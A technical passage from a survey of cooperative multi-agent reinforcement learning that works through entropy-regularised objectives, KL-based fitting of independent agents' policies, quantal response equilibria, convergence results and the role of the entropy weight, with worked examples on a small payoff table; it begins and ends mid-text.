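A low α works when one joint action is clearly best. Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Negotiated Reasoning*, consider a game in which two joint actions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are equally good. Each agent's sampler can learn the right distribution, with half the probability on each, but the agents sample separately and each plays only its own part of the joint action it drew. Each of the four possible joint actions then comes up a quarter of the time, so the team fails to coordinate half the time. *The price of decentralization* calls this the Pareto-selection problem.

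Lowering α does not break a tie between optimal joint actions, because the soft optimal joint policy gives equal payoffs equal probability at every α. Suppose (B, B) in the game with payoffs of 5, 10 and 20 also paid 20. As α approached zero, each agent would play B or C with equal probability, and the team would average 0, less than the 5 it would get by always playing (A, A). A sampler may collapse onto one of the two peaks during training, but nothing in the algorithm makes both agents' samplers collapse onto the same one. Lowering α does help when the payoffs are only nearly tied. If (B, B) paid 19, the agents would mismatch 39% of the time at α = 1 and almost never at α = 0.1.

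Sheng and colleagues' remedy, Stein variational negotiated reasoning (SVNR), orders the agents and gives each agent's network the random noise of the agents before it as input. The team then has a common random signal, and Sheng and colleagues prove that the exact version of SVNR reaches the soft optimal joint policy. They compared SVNR with earlier methods on Max of Three, a three-agent version of the quadratics game in which the better peak again has a reward of 10. The table gives average test returns as that peak narrows.

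| Method | Width 3.0 | Width 2.0 | Width 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVNR | 9.60 | 9.64 | 9.71 |
| Multiagent Soft Q-Learning | 8.92 | −0.58 | −0.34 |
| MADDPG | 2.08 | −0.66 | −0.64 |

They also tested Particle Gather, a 25-step task in which four agents steer two particles. The team gets 5 if both particles reach a landmark together and loses 2 if only one does. Multiagent Soft Q-Learning scored −0.54, worse than MADDPG's 0, while SVNR scored 4.76.

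### Larger teams and later remedies

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one-state games and that the joint action grows with the number of agents. Ten robots with six motors each would need ten samplers with 60 outputs each. Their test also didn't address partial observability, since each agent saw only a constant. In a real task, two agents with different observations could disagree about the best joint action. Sheng and colleagues note that SVNR has the same scaling problem, because at least one agent must still reason about all the others.

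Much of the other work relies on optimism, giving less weight to bad outcomes on the assumption that a partner caused them. Wei and Luke (2016) designed such an algorithm for agents that learn separately in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, applied the idea to policy gradients by setting negative advantages to zero, where the advantage measures how much better an outcome was than expected. In Zhu and colleagues' game with uniform exploration, the average payoff is −2.33. The joint action (A, A) exceeds it by 5.33 and occurs in a third of agent 1's plays of A, so A has an average clipped advantage of 1.78, against 1.56 for B, and clipping shifts agent 1's preference from B to A. Across 19 tasks, including simulated robots and the cooking game Overcooked, the method beat strong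 baselines on 13 and matched them on the rest.

Optimism becomes risky when the environment is random, because agents can mistake a lucky outcome for good teamwork. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly connects optimism to risk-seeking. In MaxMax Q-learning, which Zhu and colleagues develop for deterministic environments, each agent learns from the most valuable next state it considers possible.

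Instead, *CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) first trains agents on a version of the task with little or no penalty for failed coordination, then transfers their value estimates and stored experience to the real task. On a grid where 16 predators had to catch 16 prey, and each catch required at least three predators to act at once, this curriculum succeeded, while three established value-based methods learned nothing useful.

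A direct search over joint actions also needs enough experience of them. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) tested predators that learned a table of joint action values. Choosing the joint action with the highest value helped on a 5×5 grid with faster prey, where the team had tried most combinations. On an 8×8 grid it slowed the predators down, because the team kept choosing untried joint actions, which had the highest values.

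## Fitting independent agents to the joint policy with KL divergence

In Multiagent Soft Q-Learning, every agent models the whole team's action but uses only its own part. An approach that needs less computation gives each agent a policy over its own actions only, and trains these policies so that their product is as close as possible to the soft optimal joint policy π\*. Any policy's value is lower than the best possible value by α times the policy's reverse KL divergence from π\*, so the best team of independent agents is the product policy that minimises KL(π ‖ π\*).

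### The best reply to fixed partners

Take a game with one state. For a product policy, log π(a) is the sum of the agents' own log-probabilities, and log π\*(a) is Q(a)/α − log Z. The divergence is therefore

KL(π ‖ π\*) = Σᵢ Σ πⁱ(aⁱ) log πⁱ(aⁱ) − E[Q(a)]/α + log Z,

where the inner sum runs over agent i's actions.

Now fix every policy except agent i's. Let Qⁱ(aⁱ) be the average of Q(aⁱ, a⁻ⁱ) over the other agents' actions a⁻ⁱ, and let

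bⁱ(aⁱ) = exp( Qⁱ(aⁱ)/α )/Zⁱ,

where Zⁱ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The part of the divergence that depends on πⁱ is

Σ πⁱ(aⁱ) [ log πⁱ(aⁱ) − Qⁱ(aⁱ)/α ] = KL(πⁱ ‖ bⁱ) − log Zⁱ.

This is smallest only when πⁱ equals bⁱ. With its partners fixed, each agent therefore has exactly one best policy, a Boltzmann distribution over its own average payoffs. Liu and colleagues derive the same formula using Lagrange multipliers.

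In the payoff table, agent 1's average payoffs against a partner that plays (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) are −5, −14 and −12, so its best policy at α = 5 is (0.708, 0.117, 0.175). If agent 1 also starts from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), this update raises the team's entropy objective from 1.30 to 1.48. The gain is α times the KL divergence of agent 1's old policy from its new one.

The update takes much less computation than π\* because it uses an average over the partners' actions, which a few samples can estimate. Computing π\* requires the logarithm of a sum over all joint actions.

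Averaging also brings back relative overgeneralization. In the game where (A, A) gives a reward of 3 and a lone A gives −6, an agent's best reply at α = 1 lowers its probability of A from 0.33 to 0.16 when its partner plays at random. The target favours the best joint action, but the agent's step towards that target depends on its partner's current policy.

### The loss that networks minimise

In a game with many states, Q is the soft Q-function of the team's current policy, which a central critic estimates from stored experience. Each agent's policy is a neural network, and its loss is

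E[ α log πⁱ(aⁱ | s) − Q(s, a) ].

The states s come from the buffer of past experience, and the joint action a comes from the agents' current policies, not from the buffer as in MADDPG. The loss is the divergence above multiplied by α, without the terms that agent i cannot affect.

This is the policy loss of soft actor-critic, except that the critic is joint. When actions are continuous, each agent expresses its action as a function of random noise and updates its policy using the critic's gradient with respect to that action. For discrete actions, Liu and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation to drawing a sample.

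Sampling makes the loss noisy. With the partner above, playing C yields 20 with probability 0.2 and −20 with probability 0.8, so its payoff has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 16. Wolpert, Bieniawski and Bandari encountered this problem in *Distributed Control by Lagrangian Steepest Descent* (2004) and suggested training each agent on a private payoff with lower variance than the shared one.

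An agent that sees only its own observation oⁱ must use the same policy in every state that produces that observation. The loss then also averages over those states, and the best policy is proportional to exp( E[Q | oⁱ]/α ).

The team alternates between evaluating its policy and improving it, as a single agent does in soft actor-critic. Chen and colleagues prove that minimising the joint divergence in every state never lowers the team's soft Q-values. The same holds for any new policy that is at least as close to the Boltzmann target as the old one in every state. Following the new policy for one step and the old policy afterwards gives a soft value at least as high as the old policy's, and repeating the argument at each later step proves the result.

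If the agents see the full state and find the closest product policy in every state, Haarnoja and colleagues' proof for soft actor-critic also applies, and the team converges to its best product policy. Finding this closest policy is difficult because each agent's step is optimal only for its partners' current policies.

In *Modeling the Interaction between Agents in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2021) minimise the same joint divergence but let the agents explore together. During training, a network that sees the full state adds correlated noise to all the agents' actions. At execution, each agent uses only its own part of the policy.

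### One objective with several peaks

Agents with separate payoffs can undo one another's progress. A team with an entropy bonus avoids this as long as its agents update in turn, because all of them are improving the same quantity,

F(π¹, …, πⁿ) = E[Q(a)] + α Σᵢ H(πⁱ) = V − α KL(π ‖ π\*).

When agent i changes its policy, its partners' entropies stay the same. F therefore changes by exactly as much as agent i's own payoff plus entropy bonus, and every best reply either raises F or leaves the policy unchanged.

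F can still have several local maxima because the average payoff multiplies the agents' probabilities together, which makes it linear in each agent's policy but not in all of them jointly. At α = 5, F is 5 when two agents always play A and 20 when they always play C. Halfway between these policies, each agent plays A and C with equal probability, and they mismatch half the time. Their average payoff is −3.75 and their entropy bonus is 6.9, so F is about 3.2, lower than when both always play A or both always play C.

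A single controller would avoid this valley because it could toss one coin to choose between (A, A) and (C, C). KL divergence is convex over all joint policies, so a search among them has no suboptimal local optima. But a mixture of two product policies is usually correlated, so independent agents cannot carry it out.

The peaks in the payoff table are easy to find. If agent 2 plays A, B and C with probabilities q_A, q_B and q_C, then A pays agent 1 an average of 25q_A − 20, B pays 30q_B − 20, and C pays 40q_C − 20. At α = 5, agent 1's best reply gives the three actions probabilities in the ratio

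exp(5q_A) : exp(6q_B) : exp(8q_C).

At a fixed point, both agents are playing their best replies, which implies that they have the same policy. Solving the equations gives three local maxima.

| Fixed point near | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average payoff | F | KL(π ‖ π\*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 0.0003, 0.0003, 0.9993 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 0.17 |
| (B, B) | 0.003, 0.995, 0.003 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 2.16 |
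| (A, A) | 0.985, 0.007, 0.008 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 3.14 |

The divergences are in nats (natural-log units). V is 20.9, so the product policy near (C, C) is almost as good as the best joint policy, while the one near (A, A) falls short by 15.7. Yet neither agent has a reason to leave the neighbourhood of (A, A), because against a partner that plays C only 0.8% of the time, the average reward is −19.7 for C and 4.6 for A.

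Four more fixed points exist at α = 5. In each, the agents spread their choices over two or three actions. All four are saddle points, where a small joint shift towards one action raises F. The game without entropy also has seven equilibria, four of them randomised, and each has a counterpart among the fixed points at α = 5.

Which peak a team climbs depends on where it starts and on α.

### Quantal response equilibrium

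In game theory, these fixed points are called quantal response equilibria (QRE), which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players who respond to payoffs but do not always choose the best action. In the common "logit" version, each player chooses action aⁱ with probability proportional to exp(Qⁱ(aⁱ)/α), where Qⁱ is the average payoff against the other players' actual policies. This is the best-reply formula above, applied to every agent at once.

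The theory allows two interpretations of the randomness. A player may maximise payoff plus α times entropy, as the agents here do, or maximise payoff alone, with random noise added to the value of each action. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution scaled by α, both give the same choice probabilities.

Quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria as α goes to zero and uniform random play as α grows. At any positive α, every action has some probability, so the team has some chance of trying each joint action.

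In *Information Theory*, Wolpert uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, as Nash did for his own equilibrium, to show that at least one such equilibrium always exists. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) shows that, in any game where every player explores, the interior rest points of a continuous-time form of Q-learning are exactly these equilibria, the QRE.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes that the entropy bonus gives two-player zero-sum games exactly one QRE. A cooperative game can have more than one at low α, as the payoff table shows.

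The extra equilibria disappear when α is high enough. According to *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), Q-learning in any finite game converges to a single fixed point if the agents explore enough. For the payoff table, checking the second derivatives shows that F is concave, and so has only one peak, for every α above 20.

Physicists use the same mathematics to describe interacting particles. In mean-field theory, they approximate a Boltzmann distribution over the states of all the particles with a product distribution, in which each particle responds to the average effect of the others. *Distributed Constrained Optimization with Semicoordinate Transformations* (2008) calls the two problems "essentially identical".

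Wolpert and his co-authors gave most of this section's one-state derivation in 2004, with costs in place of payoffs. They showed that optimizing the entropy objective is equivalent to minimizing KL(π ‖ π\*), gave each agent's unique best reply, and noted that the combined problem can have several local optima. Later work in reinforcement learning extended the approach to many states and added learned critics and neural networks.

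### How fast independent learners converge

The updates so far change one agent's policy at a time. If the agents all switch to their best replies simultaneously, F may not increase. Suppose agent 1 starts with its policy from the fixed point near (A, A) and agent 2 starts with its policy from the one near (C, C). Each agent's best reply is the other's current policy, so they swap policies in every round. Their actions mismatch 99% of the time, and they earn about −19.7 per round.

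Smaller steps prevent this. Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, analyse agents that all update at once by the rule

new πⁱ(aⁱ) ∝ πⁱ(aⁱ)^(1 − ηα) × exp( η Qⁱ(aⁱ) ),

where η is the step size. The right-hand side is a weighted geometric average of the current policy and the best reply, with weight ηα on the best reply. At ηα = 1 the agent jumps all the way.

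Their result covers potential games. In such a game, when one agent changes its own action, its payoff changes by the same amount as a single function Φ, called the potential, even if the agents have different payoffs. A team game is the simplest case, because Φ is the shared payoff. Adding α times the sum of the agents' entropies to Φ gives a potential for the game with entropy, and in a team game that potential is F.

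With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and N agents, the proof requires

η ≤ 1/( 2( min{√N, 2Φ_max} + α ) ),

where Φ_max is the largest value of Φ. Under this condition no simultaneous update lowers F, and the gain is at least 1/(2η) times the KL divergence between the old and new joint policies, summed over both orders. F is bounded, so the policies must eventually almost stop changing, and an agent whose policy barely changes is close to its best reply.

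Applying the condition to the payoff table requires adding 20 to every payoff and dividing by 40. An α of 5 becomes 0.125, and the condition allows a weight of at most about 4% on the best reply. This limit is very cautious because the condition has to work for every game of this size.

Cen and colleagues measure progress by the most that any single agent could still gain by changing its policy. They start all agents from uniform policies and bound the number of iterations until the average of this gap is at most ε. In a team game, the bound is proportional to 1/(α²ε²). It does not depend on the number of agents and grows at most logarithmically with the number of actions.

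The same method can find an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game without entropy. The entropy bonus is at most α log m for an agent with m actions, so removing it increases a policy's gap by at most α log m. Choosing α = ε/(2 log m) gives a bound proportional to 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees for related gradient methods grow only as 1/ε², but they also grow in proportion to the number of agents and actions. Entropy regularisation therefore has the better bound in large games when moderate accuracy is enough.

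Cen and colleagues tested the method on random potential games with 4 agents and 20 actions each. With α = 0.01, agents reached a QRE faster, but their distance from a Nash equilibrium stopped shrinking because of the entropy. With α = 0.001, they ended much closer to a Nash equilibrium.

The theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one. Always playing (A, A) is an exact Nash equilibrium, so a team that gets stuck there still satisfies the theorem. The proof also covers only games with one state, and Cen and colleagues leave the extension to many states open. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) proves that an idealised continuous form of Q-learning converges to the set of QRE in a somewhat wider class of potential games, even when the agents learn in different ways.

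*Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result for the same update when α is larger, and the result holds in any one-state game, with or without a potential function. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and α exceeds twice the total number of actions across all agents, the gap shrinks by at least a constant factor at every iteration. The proof tracks how much each agent's average payoffs change when its partners change their policies. A large α weakens each agent's reaction to those changes, so they die out.

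The condition requires such a large entropy bonus that the resulting quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is nearly useless. In Sun and colleagues' test with three agents that have 3, 4 and 5 actions, it requires α > 24. Payoffs differ by at most 1, so an agent in the QRE plays its best action at most 4% more often than its worst. With the original payoff table, the condition requires α > 480, and the agents choose almost uniformly and receive an average payoff of −9.4. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their condition keeps the QRE from approximating a Nash equilibrium. In their experiments, agents with little or no entropy bonus failed to converge, while moderate values of α were enough for convergence, though not for steady progress at every step.

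### Reversing the KL divergence

Minimising KL(π\* ‖ π), the forward KL, leads to a different team. For a product policy,

KL(π\* ‖ π) = −H(π\*) − Σᵢ Σ mⁱ(aⁱ) log πⁱ(aⁱ),

where mⁱ is agent i's marginal policy under π\*. Every agent has its own separate term, and each term is smallest when πⁱ = mⁱ. The problem has one solution and no false peaks, and no agent needs to know what its partners are doing.

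Minimizing forward KL amounts to imitation, in which each agent sees only its part of many joint actions drawn from π\* and fits the frequencies of its own actions. Wolpert argues that forward KL is a more natural measure than reverse KL of how well one distribution approximates another, because it reflects how probable samples from the target are under the approximation.

For a team, however, the result can be poor. In the payoff table at α = 5, these marginals have an average payoff of 8.9, compared with 18.2 for π\*.

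Forward and reverse KL rank the candidate teams differently. In forward KL, the marginals are 0.51 nats from π\* and the fixed point near (C, C) is 1.97 away. In reverse KL, the marginals are 1.35 away and the fixed point is 0.17 away. Forward KL heavily penalises a team for rarely playing something that π\* plays often, such as (B, B), while reverse KL heavily penalises it for often playing something that π\* almost never plays. Mismatches between B and C account for most of the marginals' reverse divergence, since agents playing the marginals produce them 19% of the time and π\* less than 0.1% of the time.

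Forward KL spreads each agent's choices over all the good joint actions, including those that need a coordinated partner. When α is low enough for the good joint actions to form separate peaks in π\*, reverse KL settles on one of them. The agents then almost always agree, but they lose the variety of π\*. At α = 5, π\* plays (B, B) in 11% of rounds, while a team that has settled near (C, C) plays it about once in nine million rounds. If the environment changed so that (C, C) stopped working, this team would have almost no experience of an alternative.

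If π\* splits its probability evenly among k equally good joint actions, a team that always plays one of them has a KL divergence of log k nats from π\* and loses α log k on the maximum-entropy objective. The loss is entirely in entropy, because the team still earns the highest payoff.

Reverse KL also has a practical advantage, because its loss needs only samples from the agents' own policies and values from the critic. Forward KL needs samples from π\* or its marginals, which are hard to obtain when there are many joint actions.

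*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) compares forward and reverse KL as ways of improving a single agent's policy. It shows that reverse KL has stronger improvement guarantees and that reducing the forward KL can make a policy worse, although a large enough reduction improves it under additional assumptions. In the payoff table, for example, moving from the fixed point near (C, C) to the marginals cuts the forward KL by almost three-quarters but lowers F from 20.0 to 14.1.

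### Combining the two directions

*Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines both divergences for one agent with continuous actions. The method is relevant to teams because the usual Gaussian policy is a product of independent distributions, one for each action dimension, such as the torque on one robot joint. A policy for independent agents has the same form, with one distribution per agent.

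For such a policy, the forward KL has an explicit solution, in which each action dimension takes its mean and variance under the Boltzmann target. Zhang and colleagues estimate these means and variances by numerical integration over one dimension at a time. Following an idea from multi-agent learning, their critic is a sum of one value per action dimension plus a correction that depends on the whole action. The policy's loss is the reverse KL plus a penalty for deviating from the forward solution.

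On simulated robot control tasks, the combined method earned up to 30% more reward than the baselines, including standard soft actor-critic. The forward solution alone worked well on simpler tasks such as Hopper, a one-legged robot, but gave mediocre or worse results on more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in complex tasks even the best forward fit can differ greatly from a good policy.

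They also motivate the method with a small test in which gradient descent on the reverse KL failed to match a single Gaussian target after 8,000 steps. This is weaker evidence because the target is so simple that the failure may come from the step size or sampling noise.

The same combination would help a team in the payoff table. If both agents start from the marginals at α = 5, C is already their most common action, and one best reply raises its probability from 0.84 to 0.996. The forward step finds where π\* puts most of its probability, and the reverse step gets the agents to coordinate there. The team would still have to estimate the marginals of π\*, and exact ties would remain a problem. If (B, B) also had a payoff of 20, both agents would start with B and C equally likely. Each agent's best reply would also weight them equally, so the team would stay at a saddle point until noise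 pushed both agents toward the same action.

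## What the entropy weight trades off

With the entropy weight α set to 5, independent agents playing the game in the payoff table can settle near (A, A), (B, B) or (C, C), and they can't tell from their updates which is best. The weight defines the objective by setting how much reward the team will give up for randomness. It also controls how often the agents try actions that look poor, and it affects which equilibria exist and which ones the agents reach. A value that suits one of these purposes can be bad for another.

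### The most reward that entropy can cost

Let R(π) be the expected return of a joint policy π without any bonus, S(π) the discounted sum of the entropies it collects on average, and π_R a policy with the highest possible return. The soft optimal joint policy π\* maximises R + αS, so

R(π\*) + α S(π\*) ≥ R(π_R) + α S(π_R) ≥ R(π_R).

The last step holds because entropy is never negative when actions are finite. The loss in return is therefore at most α S(π\*). In any state, the entropy of a joint policy is at most the logarithm of the number of joint actions. That logarithm is the sum of log|Aᵢ| over the agents, where |Aᵢ| is the number of actions agent i has. Adding up the discounted steps gives

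R(π_R) − R(π\*) ≤ α Σᵢ log|Aᵢ| / (1 − γ).

For one round of the payoff table, the bound on the loss is 2α log 3. At α = 5 the bound is 11.0 and the actual loss is 1.8, while at α = 20 they are 43.9 and 15.8.

The bound grows with the number of agents, and in some games the loss grows almost as fast. Suppose ten agents have five actions each, α = 1, and one joint action gives a reward of 13.6 while the other roughly 9.8 million give zero. The soft optimal joint policy plays the rewarded action only 8% of the time and loses 12.6 in expected reward, against a bound of 16.1. A single agent with five actions and the same rewards would play the rewarded action more than 99.999% of the time. If a team's reward is a sum of separate contributions, the loss per agent stays the same as the team grows. If the reward depends on all agents coordinating, α has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n to keep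 the loss small.

Independent agents get the same guarantee if they find the best product policy, because some deterministic joint policy has the highest return and every deterministic joint policy is a product policy. The guarantee doesn't cover worse equilibria. At α = 5, the equilibrium near (A, A) falls 15.7 short of the highest return, more than the bound of 11.0.

In games with many steps, the entropy bonus can also draw a team towards states where its choices don't matter. Suppose a team with γ = 0.9 can either play the payoff table forever or move to an idle state where every joint action gives a reward of 0 forever. The entropy bonus in the idle state is worth 2α log 3/(1 − γ), which is 220 at α = 10, 330 at α = 15 and 439 at α = 20. Playing the table is worth V/(1 − γ), which is 253, 325 and 412 at the same values of α. The soft optimal choice at α = 15 and α = 20 is therefore to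 go idle, although the table could give a reward of 20 in every round.

Zhang and colleagues report this kind of distortion for single agents and conclude that entropy misleads learning in tasks that need precise, low-entropy policies. Close coordination needs such policies. If ten agents with five actions each must all choose the same action, only five of the roughly 9.8 million joint actions succeed.

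### From (A, A) to (C, C) and back towards chance

Liu and colleagues calculated the final policies of two agents that both start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for A, B and C and take turns switching to their exact best replies. The table below converts these policies into average payoffs and adds the payoff of π\* at the same α.

| α | Final probabilities of A, B and C | Average payoff | Average payoff of π\* |
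|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 5.0 | 19.9 |
| 5 | 0.985, 0.007, 0.008 | 4.3 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 0.022, 0.022, 0.956 | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| 15 | 0.128, 0.135, 0.737 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 0.251, 0.279, 0.470 | −7.3 | 4.2 |

The first few replies cause the jump between α = 5 and α = 10. C is a better reply than A only if the partner plays C more than five-eighths as often as A, and the ratio starts at one-third. At α = 5, agent 1 moves to (0.71, 0.12, 0.17) and agent 2 replies with (0.85, 0.05, 0.10), so the ratio falls and the team moves toward (A, A). At α = 10, agent 1's reply is much closer to uniform, at (0.53, 0.21, 0.26), and agent 2 replies with (0.44, 0.22, 0.34), which raises the ratio to 0.76. C is now the better reply, and each further update increases its advantage. Repeating the calculation at intermediate values shows that the switch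 occurs at an α between 6.7 and 6.8.

After the jump, a larger α only flattens the agents' policies. They play (C, C) 91% of the time at α = 10, 54% at α = 15 and 22% at α = 20, and each mismatch carries a penalty of 20. The best α for this starting point is therefore just above the jump. At α = 7 the team earns more than 19.

At α = 10, the independent agents get more reward than π\*. π\* spreads its choices over all three matches, but independent agents would sometimes mismatch if they did the same, so they concentrate on (C, C), which gives more reward and less entropy. At α = 15 and α = 20, they randomise heavily without coordinating and get less reward than π\*.

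Liu and colleagues trained agents on this game with their algorithm, heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic (HASAC), in which the agents update one after another. At α = 1 the team ended at (A, A), as calculated. It played (C, C) 91% of the time at α = 10 and 56% of the time at α = 15, close to the exact values. At α = 5 the trained team reached (C, C), although by the calculation it should stay near (A, A). Liu and colleagues suggest that the critic, which learns from randomly sampled past experience, adds enough noise to change the result. That is plausible, because an equilibrium near (C, C) does exist at α = 5 and a few lucky updates could move the team towards it. If so, the success at α = 5 depended on noise, which may not help in another game.

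### Equilibria that vanish as α rises

In the same game, α determines which equilibria exist. As α rises, each peak of the entropy objective F gets lower and broader, and a saddle point approaches it. When the two meet, both vanish (a saddle-node bifurcation). The peak near (A, A) vanishes at α ≈ 7.9 and the one near (B, B) at α ≈ 10.2, leaving only the peak that began near (C, C). From α = 6.8 to α = 7.9, a team that starts at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) moves away from (A, A), but a team that already plays A nearly all the time does not. Above α = 7.9, no team can stay near (A, A).

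*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* studies such transitions in a continuous form of Q-learning. Its main theorem shows that, for any factor M, there are games in which a period of exploration multiplies the agents' final payoff by at least M, and other games in which it divides the payoff by at least M. This can happen even if only one agent explores.

The paper's example of a loss is the Stag Hunt. Two agents get a reward of 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1.5 each if neither does. If only one hunts the stag, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 2. Hunting the stag gives the higher expected reward only if the partner does so more than 60% of the time. Agents that explore heavily choose almost at random, so each sees a partner who hunts the stag about half the time, and both learn to avoid it. When exploration falls again, they keep avoiding the stag and get 1.5 each, even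 if they began by hunting it together.

For two agents with two actions each and aligned interests, the paper shows that enough exploration always leads to the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action does best against a partner who picks either action with equal probability. It is the worse equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, but always the better one when the agents share one payoff, as a team does. If one agent deviates from either equilibrium, the result is one of the same two mismatched outcomes, so deviating from the equilibrium with the higher payoff always loses more.

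This guarantee doesn't extend to three actions. In the earlier game, (A, A) gives the team a reward of 3, the team loses 6 whenever exactly one agent plays A, and every other outcome gives 0. A is therefore the better choice when the partner plays A more than 40% of the time. If the only other action is B, a random partner plays A half the time, and agents that slowly reduce their exploration end at (A, A). Adding a third action C that is an exact copy of B lowers that share to a third, and the same procedure leads away from (A, A), so the team gets 0 instead of 3.

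One experiment used a two-agent potential game with ten actions per agent and random payoffs, with runs started near each of the 100 joint actions. With little exploration, the runs settled at different local optima. As exploration rose, they all moved to uniform random play, and when it fell again, they all ended at the best joint action. The paper reports this result only for this case, and the duplicate-action game shows why it need not hold in general.

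Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, extend this kind of analysis to games with several states. They track z, the logarithm of how much more likely one action is than another, and find that for slow learning it follows

dz/dt = D − αz,

where D is the current difference between the two actions' values. The second term pulls every preference back towards zero, so an early preference fades unless the agent's current values keep renewing it. At rest z = D/α, which is the Boltzmann formula. Near (A, A) at α = 5, D between A and C is 24.3 and z is 4.9, so the preference renews itself.

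Their test games give each agent its own payoff, so they are not team games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents' behaviour improves or degrades their shared environment, an intermediate level of exploration removed the outcome in which both defect, just as intermediate values were the useful ones in the payoff table.

### Scaling the reward and lowering α

The policy depends only on the ratio of reward to α. Doubling every payoff in the table at α = 10 has the same effect as halving α to 5. Haarnoja and colleagues used this in the original soft actor-critic, tuning the reward scale for each task instead of α. This is simple, but the right scale depends on the gaps between Q-values, which change as the team improves.

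Lowering α during training allows a different value for each of its roles. In the payoff table, there is only one equilibrium when α is above 10.2. If a team starts there and α falls slowly, the agents follow that equilibrium as it moves towards (C, C). Whatever their initial policies, they earn 16.5 on average at α = 10, more than 19 at α = 7 and almost 20 at α = 1. A team that starts near (A, A) with α = 1 stays there. The 72% success rate of Multiagent Soft Q-Learning in the quadratics game also came from lowering α, though each agent in that game searched over joint actions.

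The entropy weight has to start high enough to remove the bad equilibria, and the designer usually doesn't know how high that is. It must then fall slowly enough for the agents to settle at each level. Even a perfect schedule leads only to the equilibrium that develops from random play as the weight falls, which need not be the best one, as the duplicate-action game shows.

### Tuning α to an entropy target

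Automatic tuning replaces the choice of α with the choice of an entropy. Liu and colleagues adapt the method from single-agent soft actor-critic and train α to minimise

J(α) = E[ −α log π(a | s) − α H̄ ],

where H̄ is the target entropy, the states s come from stored experience and the joint actions a from the current policy. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the slope of the loss with respect to α is the entropy minus the target. If the team is more random than the target, gradient descent lowers α. If it is less random, α rises.

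This amounts to solving a constrained problem, which is to maximise the expected return while keeping the average entropy at H̄ or above. The Lagrangian of that problem, for one state, is

E[Q(s, a)] + α ( H(π) − H̄ ).

With a constraint on minimum entropy, the Lagrangian is maximised over the policy and minimised over α ≥ 0. At the solution, α measures how much reward the agents lose per unit increase in the required entropy. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the agents can act more precisely in states where this earns more reward and more randomly elsewhere.

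HASAC sets each agent's target entropy to minus the number of its action dimensions. The entropy of a continuous action can be negative, and −1 per dimension is as random as a uniform choice over an interval of width 0.37, out of a full range of width 2. Liu and colleagues tuned α automatically on eight of nine tasks with simulated robot hands and fixed it at 0.00005 on the ninth.

An entropy target doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose the target for the team in the payoff table is 0.5 nats and the agents are near (A, A) with a small α. Tuning raises α until they reach the target at about 6.4, with an average payoff of a little over 2. A team near (C, C) reaches the same target at α ≈ 10.5 and averages almost 16.

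A higher entropy target would force the team away from (A, A), since no equilibrium near it has more than about 1.4 nats of entropy. With a target of 1.5, α rises past 7.9 and the agents move to (C, C). Their entropy is then below the target, so α keeps rising to about 15, where they earn about 3. A target high enough to get the agents to the right equilibrium is too high to let them exploit it. A practical fix is to lower the target late in training, which is again a schedule.

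### Penalising distance from the previous policy

Su and Lu (2022), in *Divergence-Regularized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, object to the entropy bonus because it changes the problem that the team solves. Their method, DMAC, replaces it with a penalty for moving away from a target policy ρ:

J_ρ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − ω log( π(aₜ | sₜ)/ρ(aₜ | sₜ) ) ) ].

The weight ω has the same role as α. In the theory, ρ is the team's policy from the previous round. An action gets a bonus if it has become less likely since then and a penalty if it has become more likely, so the team commits to any one action more slowly.

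With this penalty, the team's return in the original game never falls from one round to the next. The old policy has no distance from itself, so its penalised score equals its return. The new policy maximises the penalised score, so its score is at least the old return. Its actual return is at least that score, because the penalty is never negative on average. With an entropy bonus, by contrast, a team can raise its objective while losing reward.

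Su and Lu also prove that, from a uniform start, the final value is within ω log|A|/(1 − γ) of the best possible, where |A| is the number of joint actions. This is the same bound as for the entropy bonus, with ω in place of α. The bound is very pessimistic in a game with one state. In such a game, the best new policy is proportional to ρ(a) exp(Q(a)/ω), where ρ is the old policy. After k rounds from a uniform start, the policy is proportional to exp(kQ(a)/ω), which is the soft optimal joint policy for α = ω/k, so α falls automatically as k grows. With ω = 20 in the payoff table, the team would earn 4.2 on average after the first round, 18.2 after the fourth and 20.0 after the twentieth.

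That calculation lets the team choose any joint policy. If independent agents take turns and each multiplies its old probabilities by exp(Qⁱ/ω), the starting point decides the outcome. An update multiplies the odds of C against A by

exp( (40q_C − 25q_A)/ω ),

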